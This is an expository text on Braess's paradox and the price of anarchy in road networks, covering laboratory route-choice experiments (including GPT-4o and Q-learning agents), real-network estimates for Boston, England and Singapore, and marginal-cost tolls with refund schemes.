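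The paradox can occur even when the link takes time to drive and every road slows with traffic. In Milchtaich's example, three fast roads take 1 + 6x minutes each and two slow ones take 15 + 2x. With the link open, everyone drives along the three fast roads and takes 21 minutes, but with it closed, everyone takes 20.

Milchtaich's condition for ruling out every loss of this kind is stricter. An equilibrium can never be improved for all drivers at once, whatever the travel-time functions, if and only if each route includes a road that belongs to no other route. Parallel roads pass this test. A layout fails if it contains any of three small networks:

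- Braess's network
- two pairs of parallel roads joined end to end, as in the beach example
- the same two pairs with a single road between them

The test must include the route that crosses Braess's link backwards. Without it, each of the three remaining routes would have a road that no other route uses, and the layout would wrongly pass the test.

In all three networks, a driver can take a slower road on one part of his trip and benefit from other drivers doing the same on another part, which is impossible on parallel roads.

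These theorems identify which layouts make a loss possible. Most street grids fail both tests, but whether a loss occurs depends on travel times and demand. For instance, if the time on every road is proportional to the same power of its traffic, the equilibrium is optimal on any layout. The theorems also don't cover networks with several origins or destinations, and connecting all the origins to one artificial start and all the destinations to one artificial end would change the layout.

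When drivers face different costs, higher charges can help everyone even on a series-parallel layout, which is impossible when all drivers face the same costs. If the seaside town charged half its visitors heavily for using the near beach on Saturday and the other half for using it on Sunday, everyone's cost would fall from 4 to 3.5.

### Laboratory tests with groups of 18

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested whether people who are paid for quick trips end up in the worse equilibrium. Eighteen players chose routes independently in each round. A narrow road cost each user 10 points for every player on it, and a wide road cost each user 210. Without the link, the players split evenly in equilibrium, nine to a route, and each pays 90 + 210 = 300 points. With the link, all 18 use both narrow roads in equilibrium, and each pays 180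 + 180 = 360.

The groups played 40 rounds on each network. Some began without the link and others with it, and the order did not affect their choices. Traffic fluctuated throughout and settled slowly. With experience, the players moved towards the equilibrium, even though their earnings fell sharply.

On average over all 40 rounds, 14.8 of the 18 players crossed the link. With that many, the route over the link costs about 328 points and an old route about 374, which averages to 336 per player. By this rough calculation, the link raised the average cost by a little more than half of the predicted 60 points.

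Gisches and Rapoport repeated the test on a larger network with 180 students in ten groups of 18. Four routes led from origin to destination, and two free links created two more. The predicted cost was 190 points without the links and 240 with them. Each group played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without, so that nobody could learn the better pattern beforehand. Five groups saw everyone's choices after each round. Players in the other five learned only their own earnings and how many players had used their route.

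| Last ten rounds on each network | Prediction | Groups that saw all choices | Groups that saw only their own route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players on the two new routes, out of 18 | 18 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Average cost with the links | 240 | 235.6 | 234.6 |
| Average cost without the links | 190 | 199.4 | 194.8 |

The links therefore raised costs by 18 to 20 per cent, less than the predicted 26 per cent. The difference arose partly because players on the network without links never spread themselves over the four routes quite as well as they could have. Individual behaviour varied widely. In one typical group, one player never changed route on either network, while four others switched in almost every round.

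Players who saw only their own route moved to the new routes more slowly than players with better information, and earned 11 per cent more while the links were open.

These experiments are good evidence that people follow the incentives in Braess's network, even when doing so costs them money and they have dozens of rounds to notice. The experiments cannot show how often real roads create those incentives, because the experimenters chose the travel costs to produce the paradox.

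### Software agents in the same game

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, gave the 18-player game to copies of GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The agents played 40 rounds under instructions adapted from those for the human subjects. Since the model had no memory between rounds, the researchers had to describe the earlier rounds to it, and they compared eight ways of doing so. The descriptions differed in whether they gave a full transcript or a summary, whether they reported an agent's earnings or its "regret" (how much more the best route would have earned), and whether they showed everyone's choices or only the agent's own.

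| Players | Average number crossing the link, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 18 |
| Human subjects | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o with a summary of its own choices and regrets | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o with a summary of its own choices and earnings | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o with a summary of everyone's choices and its own earnings | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o with a transcript, everyone's choices and its own earnings | 4.7 |

Agents with full transcripts tended to move in herds, so the low number in the last row is not a sign of cooperation. On the network without the link, only about 15 per cent of them took the emptier route in an average round. When agents split 15 and 3, they lose an average of 340 points instead of 300, so herding can waste two thirds as many points as the link does at equilibrium. Because the results depended so much on how past rounds were described, the close match with equilibrium in some versions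 is weak evidence about how language models in general would choose routes.

In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) used much simpler agents. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of the travel time on each route and usually takes the route with the lowest estimate. After each trip, it moves that route's estimate towards the actual travel time by a fraction of the difference, called the learning rate. One hundred such agents played Roughgarden's version for 100,000 rounds, choosing a route at random one per cent of the time.

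The agents often failed to settle at the two-hour equilibrium. Average travel time dropped suddenly towards 1.5 hours, rose slowly back towards two, then dropped again. These cycles depended on outdated estimates. An agent learns only about the route it takes, so one that has left the link does not immediately learn when the link becomes quick again. When agents updated all their estimates at once, the cycles disappeared and travel times rose.

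Average travel times were lowest when all agents had a learning rate of about 0.6 to 0.8. But if everyone else uses 0.6, a single agent does best with a rate of about 0.01, which averages out the fluctuations the others cause. Individual and common interests therefore conflict again when separate owners choose their agents' learning rates. A single operator could avoid this by setting the same rate for all agents.

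More information about other routes pushed both the Q-learners and the human subjects towards the bad equilibrium. Information about other agents' choices had the opposite effect on GPT-4o agents, keeping more of them off the link. It is therefore risky to use one kind of agent to predict how another will respond to traffic information.

### Finding the road to close

Closing Braess's link cuts every driver's trip back to 1.5 hours. The authority needs no one's cooperation, because the even split is an equilibrium once the link is gone. A high enough toll on the link would have the same effect on traffic. In a large network, the difficulty is finding the right road to close or toll.

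Roughgarden studied how to choose which roads to keep so that the equilibrium trip takes as little time as possible. If travel times are affine, the trip with every road kept takes at most 4/3 as long as it would with the best choice of roads. He proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP. Few computer scientists expect P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

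Roughgarden's proof builds a puzzle known to be hard into Braess's network. The puzzle is to decide whether a one-way network contains two routes, each between a given pair of junctions, that never meet. Roughgarden makes all the roads in the puzzle take no time to drive and connects them to the suburb and the station by two narrow and two wide roads. If the two routes exist, closing all the other roads in the puzzle gives a trip of 1.5 hours. If they do not, the trip takes at least two hours whatever the authority closes. An algorithm that guaranteed a ratio below 4/3 would tell these cases apart and so solve the puzzle. It is therefore hard even to tell a network with no harmful roads from one where closures could cut the trip by a quarter.

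This result concerns the worst case. A planner can still test closures one at a time by calculating the new equilibrium for each, as researchers have done on city maps. Testing every combination of closures is much harder, because 20 candidate roads allow about a million combinations.

Closures can help much more when travel times rise steeply. Roughgarden constructed a network with six junctions on which the equilibrium trip takes three hours. Closing two links that take no time to cross cuts the trip to one hour, because traffic spreads over three routes instead of two and the traffic on each narrow road falls just below the level at which delays begin. With one origin and one destination, closures can shorten the trip by at most a factor of n/2 on a network with n junctions, rounded down if n is odd. Larger versions of Roughgarden's network reach this limit.

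Harmful roads may be common in theory. Gisches and Rapoport cite a 2006 result by Gregory Valiant and Roughgarden that, in random networks with linear travel times, the probability that some closure would shorten the trip approaches one as the number of junctions grows. But streets are not random networks, and Valiant and Roughgarden wrote that remarkably little was known about how common the paradox is in reality.

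### Stuttgart, 42nd Street and Seoul

Evidence of the paradox on real streets would have to show that the same trips became quicker after a road closure even though no fewer people drove. Gisches and Rapoport call the field evidence mostly anecdotal. Michailidis and colleagues write that researchers have observed the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul. However, the Boston result was calculated from a road map, not measured during an actual closure.

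The Stuttgart story goes back to the mathematician Walter Knödel, who remarked in the late 1960s that major road improvements in the city centre had not brought the expected benefits. Traffic reportedly improved only after the city closed part of a new road. This fits Braess's explanation, but new roads can also fail to relieve congestion because they attract more trips.

New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in April 1990, and congestion nearby reportedly fell. This is the weakest of the three cases because the closure lasted one day, a Sunday, and drivers who had heard about the event could have stayed away.

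Seoul's removal of the Cheonggye Expressway in the 2000s is more informative because the change was permanent, and traffic around the city reportedly sped up. But the city removed the road as part of a large project to restore the stream beneath it, and some people may have stopped driving, as happened in the French city of Rouen after a fire closed a bridge in 2012. The other bridges in Rouen carried more cars, but the total number crossing the river fell. Without a count of trips, the faster traffic in Seoul is consistent with Braess's paradox but does not establish it.

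## Boston, Singapore and England: the loss measured on real roads

Every estimate of the price of anarchy on real roads is partly a calculation, because nobody can observe the system optimum in a city whose drivers choose their own routes. Researchers take the demand for each origin-destination pair and a travel-time function for each road, compute the equilibrium and the system optimum, and compare the total travel times. Some use recorded traffic in place of the computed equilibrium. Estimates range from almost exactly 1 to 2.3, and much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers measured and assumed.

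### One trip across Boston

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled the main roads of Boston and Cambridge as 246 one-way segments between 88 intersections. They took road lengths and lane numbers from Google Maps, and assumed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour everywhere and a capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour per lane. They calculated travel times with the Bureau of Public Roads formula, but replaced the usual coefficient of 0.15 and power of 4 with 0.2 and 10, which earlier work had fitted to traffic data. With these values, a road at one and a half times capacity takes 12.5 times as long to travel as when it is empty, compared with 1.8 times under the usual values, mainly because of the higher power.

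The model uses hypothetical demand, with a varying number of drivers all travelling from Harvard Square to Boston Common on otherwise empty roads. The price of anarchy starts at 1, rises and falls several times as the number of drivers increases, and peaks at about 1.30 with 10,000 vehicles an hour. At that peak, the equilibrium takes 30 per cent longer than the optimum, so perfect routing would save 23 per cent of travel time, not the 30 per cent that Youn and colleagues describe as wasted. The same method gave a price of anarchy of up to 1.24 for trips between Borough and Farringdon stations in London, and up to 1.28 for trips from Washington Market Park to the Queens Midtown Tunnel in New York.

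Each figure is the peak for one chosen trip, at the level of demand where selfish routing does the most harm. Youn and colleagues call 10,000 vehicles an hour realistic for Boston, but real traffic of that volume would be heading to many different places.

Youn and colleagues also closed each road segment in turn and recomputed the equilibrium. Most closures made trips slower, but six of the 246 in Boston, seven of the 217 in London and twelve of the 319 in New York made them faster, as in Braess's network. Since all drivers in the model make the same trip and take equally long at equilibrium, each of these closures saves every driver time and is therefore a Pareto improvement. On real streets, such a closure might not be one, because it would also affect people making other trips. They note that a different origin and destination could change which roads slow traffic, and how many do.

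### Working backwards from traffic data

Researchers used 2012 data to estimate both the demand and the travel-time function for the highways of Eastern Massachusetts. They had minute-by-minute average speeds for thousands of road segments, along with the roads' capacities, and used a standard relation between speed and flow to infer how many vehicles were on each road.

The researchers recovered the travel-time function by inverse optimisation. They took the flows as given, assumed that they were an equilibrium, and searched for the function that came closest to making them one. If travel times are held fixed at the values a good candidate function gives for these flows, no other pattern serving the same demand should have a much lower total travel time. This is the variational inequality from the proof of the 4/3 bound, with a little slack for errors in the data. To keep the search manageable,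 the researchers used one polynomial curve for all roads, with delay depending on the ratio of flow to capacity. They then adjusted the demand until the model's flows came close to the recorded ones.

*System optimal routing and distribution of benefits on national road networks* (Roocroft, Punzo and Ramli, 2025) reports ratios of equilibrium to efficient travel time from 1 to 2.3, with a monthly average of 1.5. At that average, better routing would save a third of all travel time on these highways, more than the Boston model's peak estimate.

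There are reasons to doubt such a large figure. The daily estimates for a small highway network showed no obvious correlation with those for a larger network that contained it. The researchers also divided the travel time of the recorded flows by that of a computed optimum. If they underestimated demand, the optimum carries less traffic than the real roads did, and the ratio rises even if every driver is already on the best route for everyone.

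### England's motorways

Roocroft and colleagues used similar methods on England's Strategic Road Network, the motorways and trunk roads that the national road authority runs, and found almost no loss. Sensors in the road surface, roughly every 500 metres, collected the data between September 2018 and August 2019. The model has 278 road segments. The researchers fitted a separate travel-time function to each of 231 segments and used the standard values of the Bureau of Public Roads formula for the rest. Like the Massachusetts researchers, they inferred demand from traffic flows.

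| Workday period | Total at equilibrium, hours | Total at the optimum, hours | Price of anarchy | Ratio with the observed total in place of the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 am to 10 am | 87,797 | 87,662 | 1.0015 | 1.09 |
| 10 am to 4 pm | 87,835 | 87,709 | 1.0014 | 1.05 |
| 4 pm to 8 pm | 82,921 | 82,831 | 1.0011 | 1.13 |

The last column results from the model's errors. The model's equilibrium has a total travel time 5 to 11 per cent below the observed one. If Roocroft and colleagues had divided observed travel time by the computed optimum, as was done for Massachusetts, they would have reported a loss of 5 to 13 per cent, nearly all of it due to the mismatch between model and data. Instead, they computed both totals with the same model, so many of its errors affect both. Still, the model's flow on a segment is off by about 32 per cent on average, so the third decimal place means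 little.

A low ratio is still plausible for this network. Its segments are long, so the time it takes to drive them when empty far exceeds the delay that rerouting could remove. Traffic on 90 of the 278 segments can't be rerouted, because those segments are the only way to reach some part of the network. Two simplifications also lower the ratio. The researchers averaged demand over four to six hours, which flattens the rush-hour peaks, and left out the smaller roads that drivers could use as alternatives.

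The gains and losses from rerouting vary across the country. On the 24 segments around Birmingham, total travel time at equilibrium is 1.5 to 2.6 per cent higher than at the optimum, more than ten times the national figure. Roocroft and colleagues divide the network into North, Middle and South, and find that the North gains most from rerouting, especially in the morning, at the expense of the Middle, even though Birmingham is in the Middle. The Middle also has the highest average external delay per segment, so a toll equal to that delay would be highest, on average, in the region that gains least time.

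These regional figures total the time vehicles spend on a region's roads, and can fall simply because the optimal routing sends some vehicles outside the region. They do not show whether the diverted drivers arrive sooner or later, so the study does not establish whether any rerouting would be a Pareto improvement.

### Why the ratio peaks at intermediate demand

The results for Boston and England differ partly because the studies used different levels of traffic. Youn and colleagues looked for the demand at which the ratio is highest, while Roocroft and colleagues used average demand over several hours. Roads A and B from the first example, which take 10 + x/100 and 25 + x/200 minutes, show how much the level of traffic can matter.

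| Drivers per hour | Minutes per trip at equilibrium | Minutes wasted per hour, all drivers | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 17.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 417 | 1.021 |
| 1,500 | 25 | 3,750 | 1.111 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 3,750 | 1.043 |
| 6,000 | 40 | 3,750 | 1.016 |
| 12,000 | 60 | 3,750 | 1.005 |

Up to 750 drivers an hour, even the optimum puts everyone on A. Between 750 and 1,500 the optimum sends some drivers along B, but left to themselves they all stay on A, and the waste grows. Beyond 1,500 drivers use B of their own accord. The waste then stays at 3,750 minutes an hour while total travel time keeps rising, so the ratio sinks back towards 1. (With the fourth power of the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the waste itself would eventually shrink as well.)

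*When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) proves that the price of anarchy approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic on any network whose travel-time functions are polynomials, as long as each origin-destination pair keeps a fixed share of total demand. Each pair usually has a single quickest route when the roads are empty. In that case, both the equilibrium and the optimum use only that route until demand reaches some threshold, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1 below that threshold.

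Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the delay a driver causes others is always four times his own congestion delay. In heavy traffic, congestion delay is much longer than the time the roads take when empty, so a driver's quickest route is also very nearly the one that adds least to total travel time.

The theorem extends beyond polynomials to functions that grow steadily enough. Roughly, the effect of doubling the traffic on a road's travel time must settle down to a fixed factor as traffic becomes very light or very heavy, and the roads must be comparable with one another in these limits. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with three parallel roads that take

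x^d(1 + ½ sin(log x)), x^d and x^d(1 + ½ cos(log x))

For d of 2 or more, these functions are smooth and get steeper as traffic grows, as expected of a road. But the first and third keep wavering around the second at every scale, so the best split of traffic keeps changing. As demand grows, the price of anarchy swings forever between two values, both above 1. Nobody has suggested that real roads behave like this, but the example shows that the theorem needs some condition on growth, because smooth, steepening functions are not enough.

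The width of the intermediate range depends on the network. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues computed the ratio for a simplified road map of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, a standard test case with 528 origin-destination pairs. The ratio is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, then rises, and has fallen back to about 1.005 by the typical demand of 360,000 trips an hour.

Between the extremes, the ratio does not rise and fall in a single smooth hump. In *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, Wang, Shao and Wu (2026) prove that for ordinary travel-time functions the ratio changes smoothly with demand while the routes in use stay the same, and can have a kink only where a route comes into or falls out of use. With linear functions and all demand growing in proportion, they found 247 demand levels at which the optimum in Sioux Falls changes its routes. The equilibrium makes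 the matching change at exactly twice each level. Likewise, the optimum starts to use road B at 750 drivers an hour, and the equilibrium at 1,500.

In the Sioux Falls model, extra traffic between one pair of places also caused kinks by changing the routes of drivers on other trips. This is another reason not to treat a single trip across Boston as representative of the city.

### Singapore's schoolchildren

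A ratio near 1 can thus occur on an empty road or a severely jammed one, and all the estimates so far assume that drivers are in equilibrium. Data from Singapore are relevant to both problems because they track individual people. In 2016, tens of thousands of pupils there carried a sensor that recorded their position every 13 seconds. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) used these records in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* to reconstruct 32,588 morning journeys from home to school by 15,875 of the pupils.

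They divided the total recorded travel time by the total time that Google Directions gave for the best routes, so they needed no travel-time functions and no estimate of the city's demand. The overall ratio was 1.11 using Google's times for a Tuesday morning and 1.22 using those for a quiet Sunday morning. For bus and train journeys it was about 1. For cars it was 1.40 against Tuesday's times and 1.94 against Sunday's.

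Monnot and colleagues present 1.11 and 1.22 as lower and upper bounds on the price of anarchy. The upper bound is reasonable, since no coordinator could get people to school faster than on nearly empty roads. The lower bound is not reliable, because it mainly measures how much longer people take than they would on their own quickest route. It relies on Google's Tuesday times, which are for the quickest route through existing traffic. At an exact equilibrium everyone is already on such a route, so the ratio would be 1 however much time the equilibrium wasted.

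*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), a revised version of the work, kept only the comparison with uncongested travel and renamed it the "stress of catastrophe". With Google's most optimistic driving times and no waiting at stops and stations, the ratio was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. Unlike the price of anarchy, this ratio keeps rising as a jam gets worse. It is a loose upper limit on the price of anarchy because it counts all congestion as loss, including what would remain under perfect routing.

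The researchers also measured each pupil's regret, the extra time the pupil took compared with the fastest comparable pupil. Pupils were comparable if they lived within about 400 metres of each other, left within the same 20 minutes, went to the same school and both travelled by car or both by public transport. Excluding the fastest pupil in each group, the median regret was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean about 6 minutes, on journeys that averaged 29 minutes. Some of this regret may not be due to the choice of road, because even comparable pupils can start a few streets and several minutes apart.

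Most pupils nevertheless kept to their habits. Of those who used the same means of transport every day, about 94 per cent also took the same route. Traffic can evidently settle into a stable pattern even when some travellers have not found the quickest route.

*Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020), a later analysis of the same experiment, warns that the pupils sampled may not represent the population. Few schools are in the city centre, where many adults work.

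| Place | Demand | Travel times | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, London, New York | Assumed, one trip per city | Formula with assumed capacities | Peaks of 1.30, 1.24 and 1.28 |
| Eastern Massachusetts | Inferred from speeds | Inferred from speeds | 1 to 2.3, average 1.5 |
| England | Inferred from road sensors | Mostly fitted to road sensors | 1.001 to 1.002 |
| Singapore | Recorded journeys | Recorded, compared with Google's times | At most about 1.2 to 1.3 |

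Roocroft and colleagues also list earlier results of 1.06 to 1.09 for Santiago, Anaheim and Chicago, and of about 1 for Beijing. These studies computed both equilibrium and efficient traffic from partly artificial demand. Taken together, the estimates suggest that the loss across a whole network on an ordinary day is more likely to be a few per cent than a third, with larger losses on particular trips at particular hours.

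### If drivers are not in equilibrium

The Singapore data suggest that many people take routes noticeably slower than the best available, so actual traffic may waste more or less time than the computed equilibrium. Cheng and Jiang show that, with linear travel-time functions, total travel time can be up to twice that of the exact equilibrium if drivers accept routes up to a third slower than the quickest. If they accept routes up to 50% slower, total travel time can also be a quarter lower than at the exact equilibrium, which is the most that perfect routing could save on such roads.

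These are worst cases, but they mean that even an accurately computed price of anarchy is not by itself an estimate of what a coordinator could save. The coordinator starts from actual traffic, and some of the savings could come from showing drivers a quicker route.

### Queues

A static travel-time function gives one travel time for each level of flow, but on a real road the same number of vehicles per hour can mean free-flowing traffic or a crawling queue. Roocroft and colleagues partly address this by using the density of vehicles on the road to estimate how many drivers want to use it, which can exceed the flow the sensors count. But they still treat each road separately, while a real queue can grow back through a junction and delay drivers who weren't going to use the blocked road.

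This omission could hide large losses. *A microsimulation based analysis of the price of anarchy in traffic routing*, a study in the European Commission's research repository, simulates individual vehicles on a small network like Braess's. Roocroft and colleagues report its values for the price of anarchy as 1.6 to 2.6, depending on how the simulated drivers behave. This type of network is known to be inefficient, so these values are weak evidence about the average city. They do show that the price of anarchy can exceed the 4/3 in Braess's example once vehicles queue.

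### Hours saved and trips not taken

Even when the ratio is small, the total time lost can be large. In England, optimal routing would save 90 to 135 hours, depending on the period. If these totals are for one hour of traffic, as flows in vehicles per hour imply, that is about 1,650 hours each workday, or some five seconds on an hour's drive. For Singapore, Monnot and colleagues assume 2.6 million commuters whose trips would average 21 minutes without congestion. With those figures, each increase of 0.01 in their ratio adds about 9,000 hours of travel a day, but only 13 seconds per person. Whether the savings are worth pursuing depends on how much it costs to coordinate the drivers.

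The price of anarchy also takes the number of car trips as given. Monnot and colleagues compared about 1,400 groups of neighbouring pupils in which some travelled by car and others by bus or train. The fastest pupil came by car in nearly 80 per cent of the groups, and pupils on public transport took on average eight and a half minutes longer than the fastest car user. Each pupil on public transport might save time by switching to a car, but if they all did, traffic would slow for everybody. The price of anarchy could even fall, because it compares two ways of routing the larger number of cars and does not include the option of having fewer.

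The ratio also doesn't account for differences between people or between days. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) models Zurich with 525 road segments and 14,178 simulated trips, and computes the ratio under several assumptions about how far one group's costs can be compared with another's. The toll at which the network looks least efficient changes with the assumption. *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) treats demand as uncertain and compares the worst congestion that can arise under equilibrium and system-optimal routing. The equilibrium can perform better than the system optimum by this measure, which never happens when the measure is total travel time at a known demand.

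## Charging each driver for the delay he causes

Closing a road helps only in networks like Braess's, where an extra road slows traffic. In other networks, all the roads should stay open, but drivers need an incentive to spread out differently among them. In 1920, Pigou proposed taxing each driver for the delay he causes others. With this tax, the route that minimizes a driver's own travel time plus tax is also the one that adds least to total travel time.

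The marginal-cost toll on each road is the monetary value of the external delay x·c′(x) at the system optimum. If all drivers value time equally, tolls are easiest to state in hours. A toll of half an hour is the amount a driver would pay to save half an hour, and his cost is his travel time plus his tolls.

### Why the tolls produce the optimum

Let f* be the flow on a road at the system optimum, and let the toll there be fixed at f*·c′(f*). At the optimal flow, using the road then costs a driver

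c(f*) + f*·c′(f*)

At the system optimum, the routes in use have the lowest sum of these expressions. With the tolls in place, this sum is a driver's travel time plus his tolls. No driver can lower that total by switching routes, so the system optimum is an equilibrium.

Every equilibrium of the tolled network has the same total travel time. A fixed toll raises a road's cost by the same amount at every flow, so the Beckmann potential stays convex. As without tolls, flows can then differ between equilibria only on roads where the travel time is flat. On those roads the slope c′ and the toll are both zero, so the differences don't change total travel time. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten published the basic result in 1956.

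The toll can also vary with traffic, so that drivers pay x·c′(x) at the road's current flow x. They then face a cost of c(x) + x·c′(x), and the equilibrium is the system optimum as long as x·c(x) is convex. *Avoiding Perverse Incentives in Affine Congestion Games* (Brown and Marden, 2024) points out that the toll agency then needs to know only each road's own traffic and travel-time function. A fixed toll does not require convexity, but the agency must first calculate f*, which depends on demand.

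### Costs before and after a refund

The table applies these tolls to the networks of Pigou and Braess, with all amounts in hours per driver.

| Network | Toll | Cost without tolls | Cost with tolls | Revenue | Cost after an equal refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigou's roads | 0.5 on the narrow road | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Pigou's roads, wide road takes 1.2 | 0.6 on the narrow road | 1 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
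| Braess's network | 0.5 on each narrow road | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Braess's network | 0.5 on the link | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

On Pigou's roads, the toll moves half the drivers to the wide road. The others save half an hour but pay a toll worth the same amount, so each driver's travel time and toll still add up to 1. The only gain is the toll revenue, which averages 0.25 per driver.

With the slower wide road, the toll makes traffic efficient but leaves every driver worse off until the revenue is refunded. Drivers on the narrow road spend 0.6 hours and pay 0.6, for a total of 1.2, and the rest travel for 1.2 hours. An equal refund of 0.36 per driver lowers everyone's total to 0.84, compared with 1 before the toll. Rerouting this traffic can help every driver only if it is combined with payments.

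An equal refund leaves no driver worse off whenever drivers share an origin and a destination and value time equally. Travel time plus toll is the same for every driver, so it equals the average travel time plus the average toll. The refund returns the average toll, so each driver bears only the average travel time at the optimum. This is less than he spent travelling before the tolls if the equilibrium wasted any time.

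On Braess's network, tolls on the two narrow roads keep drivers off the link. A trip across it would total two hours, with an hour of driving and two tolls worth half an hour each. An old route also totals two hours, with an hour and a half of driving and one toll. If anyone crossed the link, that trip would become more expensive than the old routes. A toll worth half an hour on the link alone has the same effect on traffic, and nobody pays it, so everyone gains without a refund.

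Different tolls can produce the same traffic, because only the difference between the tolls on two roads affects which road drivers choose. For roads A and B from the first example, the marginal-cost tolls are 15 and 7.5 minutes, and they raise each driver's travel time plus toll from 30 minutes to 40. A toll of 7.5 minutes on A alone also produces the optimum, but raises this total only to 32.5 minutes.

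### Drivers who value time differently

Suppose that half of Pigou's drivers would pay $30 to save an hour and the other half $10. Without a toll, everyone spends an hour on the narrow road. At the optimum, the narrow road is half an hour quicker than the wide one, which is worth $15 to each driver in the first group and $5 to each in the second. Any toll between these amounts sends the first group to the narrow road and the second to the wide one. With a $10 toll, the combined cost of time and toll for each driver in the first group is $25, down from $30. The second group still travels for an hour and pays no toll, so nobody loses even before the refund.

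The second group does lose if the wide road takes 1.2 hours. At the optimum, 60 per cent of drivers then take the narrow road, including a fifth of the second group. The toll must be $6 to split that group, because that is what its members would pay to save 0.6 hours.

| | Cost to a driver who values an hour at $30 | Cost to a driver who values an hour at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| No toll | $30.00 | $10.00 |
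| Toll of $6, no refund | $24.00 | $12.00 |
| Toll of $6, equal refund of $3.60 | $20.40 | $8.40 |
| Toll of $6, all revenue to the second group | $24.00 | $4.80 |

In *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003) proved that a single toll per road can produce the optimum even when drivers value time differently, provided that all drivers share one origin and one destination and everyone cares at least slightly about money. One older solution charged different drivers different tolls on the same road, so the agency had to know each driver's value of time. The 2003 proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which shows that the tolls exist but not how to find them. For finitely many values of time and convex travel-time functions, the paper also gives a method of computing the tolls.

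*Tolls for Heterogeneous Selfish Users in Multicommodity Networks and Generalized Congestion Games* (Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian, 2004) extended the result to any number of origins and destinations, with a proof that constructs the tolls. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos did the same independently. In *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Selfish Users with Elastic Demands*, they also let the number of trips depend on the cost of a trip.

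Linear programming gives an intuition for these results. Suppose the flow on each road is fixed at f*, which also fixes every travel time, so that f* acts as the number of places on the road. A coordinator then assigns drivers to routes to minimize the total cost of their travel time, valuing each driver's hours at his own rate. The price of a road is the amount that one more place on it would save. When drivers pay these prices, the best assignment gives each driver his cheapest route, counting both his time and the prices, so the prices serve as tolls. On Pigou's roads, one more place on the narrow road would save $5 and one fewer would cost $15, so any toll between $5 and $15 works.

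### Refunds that leave every group better off

With one origin and one destination, refunding the tolls equally still leaves everyone better off, however much drivers differ in how they value time. A driver who picked his route at random, with odds equal to the routes' shares of traffic, would on average spend the average travel time and pay the average toll, which the refund returns. He does at least as well by choosing the route that is cheapest for him, counting both time and toll. His final cost is therefore at most the average travel time at the optimum, valued at his own rate, which is less than his cost before the tolls.

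This argument fails when there are several origins and destinations, because the average trip between one pair of places can become slower even as total travel time falls. In 2010 the transport researchers Xiaolei Guo and Hai Yang showed that refunds can leave every class of drivers better off if and only if the tolls reduce the total cost of travel time, with each driver's hours valued at his own rate. Drivers in a class make the same trip and value their time equally, and refunds may differ between classes.

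The condition follows from comparing the tolls with the compensation owed. Compensating every class exactly would take the tolls paid, plus the new cost of travel time, minus the old. The agency already holds the tolls, so it has money left over exactly when the new cost of travel time is lower than the old.

Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2023), in *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes*, also consider who gains most. Earlier researchers had proved that tolls without refunds always widen wealth inequality among drivers making the same trip. Jalota and colleagues prove that suitable tolls and refunds can make every group better off and reduce the total cost of travel time without widening inequality. Among all schemes that help every group, one achieves both the lowest total cost and the lowest inequality. If the measure of inequality is the Gini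 coefficient, the refunds should first raise the incomes of the poorest groups. The last row of the table above fits this pattern if the drivers with the lower value of time are also poorer.

Their target differs slightly from the system optimum because it gives more weight to the time of drivers who value it more. In the $6 example, the total cost of travel time is lowest when only the first group uses the narrow road. This lowers the average cost from $14.40 to $13.50 but raises the average travel time from 0.84 to 0.85 hours.

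Refunds must not depend on the route a driver takes, or they would cancel the tolls. Jalota and colleagues let refunds depend on a driver's income, value of time and trip. They assume that the agency knows all three, so they describe their results as theoretical limits. In practice, drivers would have a reason to misstate this information to get a larger refund. The model also holds the number of trips fixed, but a refund paid only to people who drive would encourage driving.

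### Setting the toll without knowing demand

A fixed toll set for the wrong level of traffic usually still helps. Suppose the agency expects only a quarter of the actual traffic on Pigou's roads and sets a toll of 0.25. Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini calculate in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) that three quarters of the drivers then use the narrow road. Total travel time is 9/16 + 1/4, or about 0.81, compared with 1 without a toll and 0.75 at the optimum. The toll therefore achieves three quarters of the possible saving.

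Larger errors can do harm. With a wide road that takes 1.2 hours, the correct toll is 0.6.

| Toll, hours | Share on the narrow road | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

For tolls of 0.2 hours or more, the extra travel time equals the square of the error in the toll. A toll that is a third too high or too low loses only a quarter of the saving, but a toll of more than an hour makes travel times longer than having no toll.

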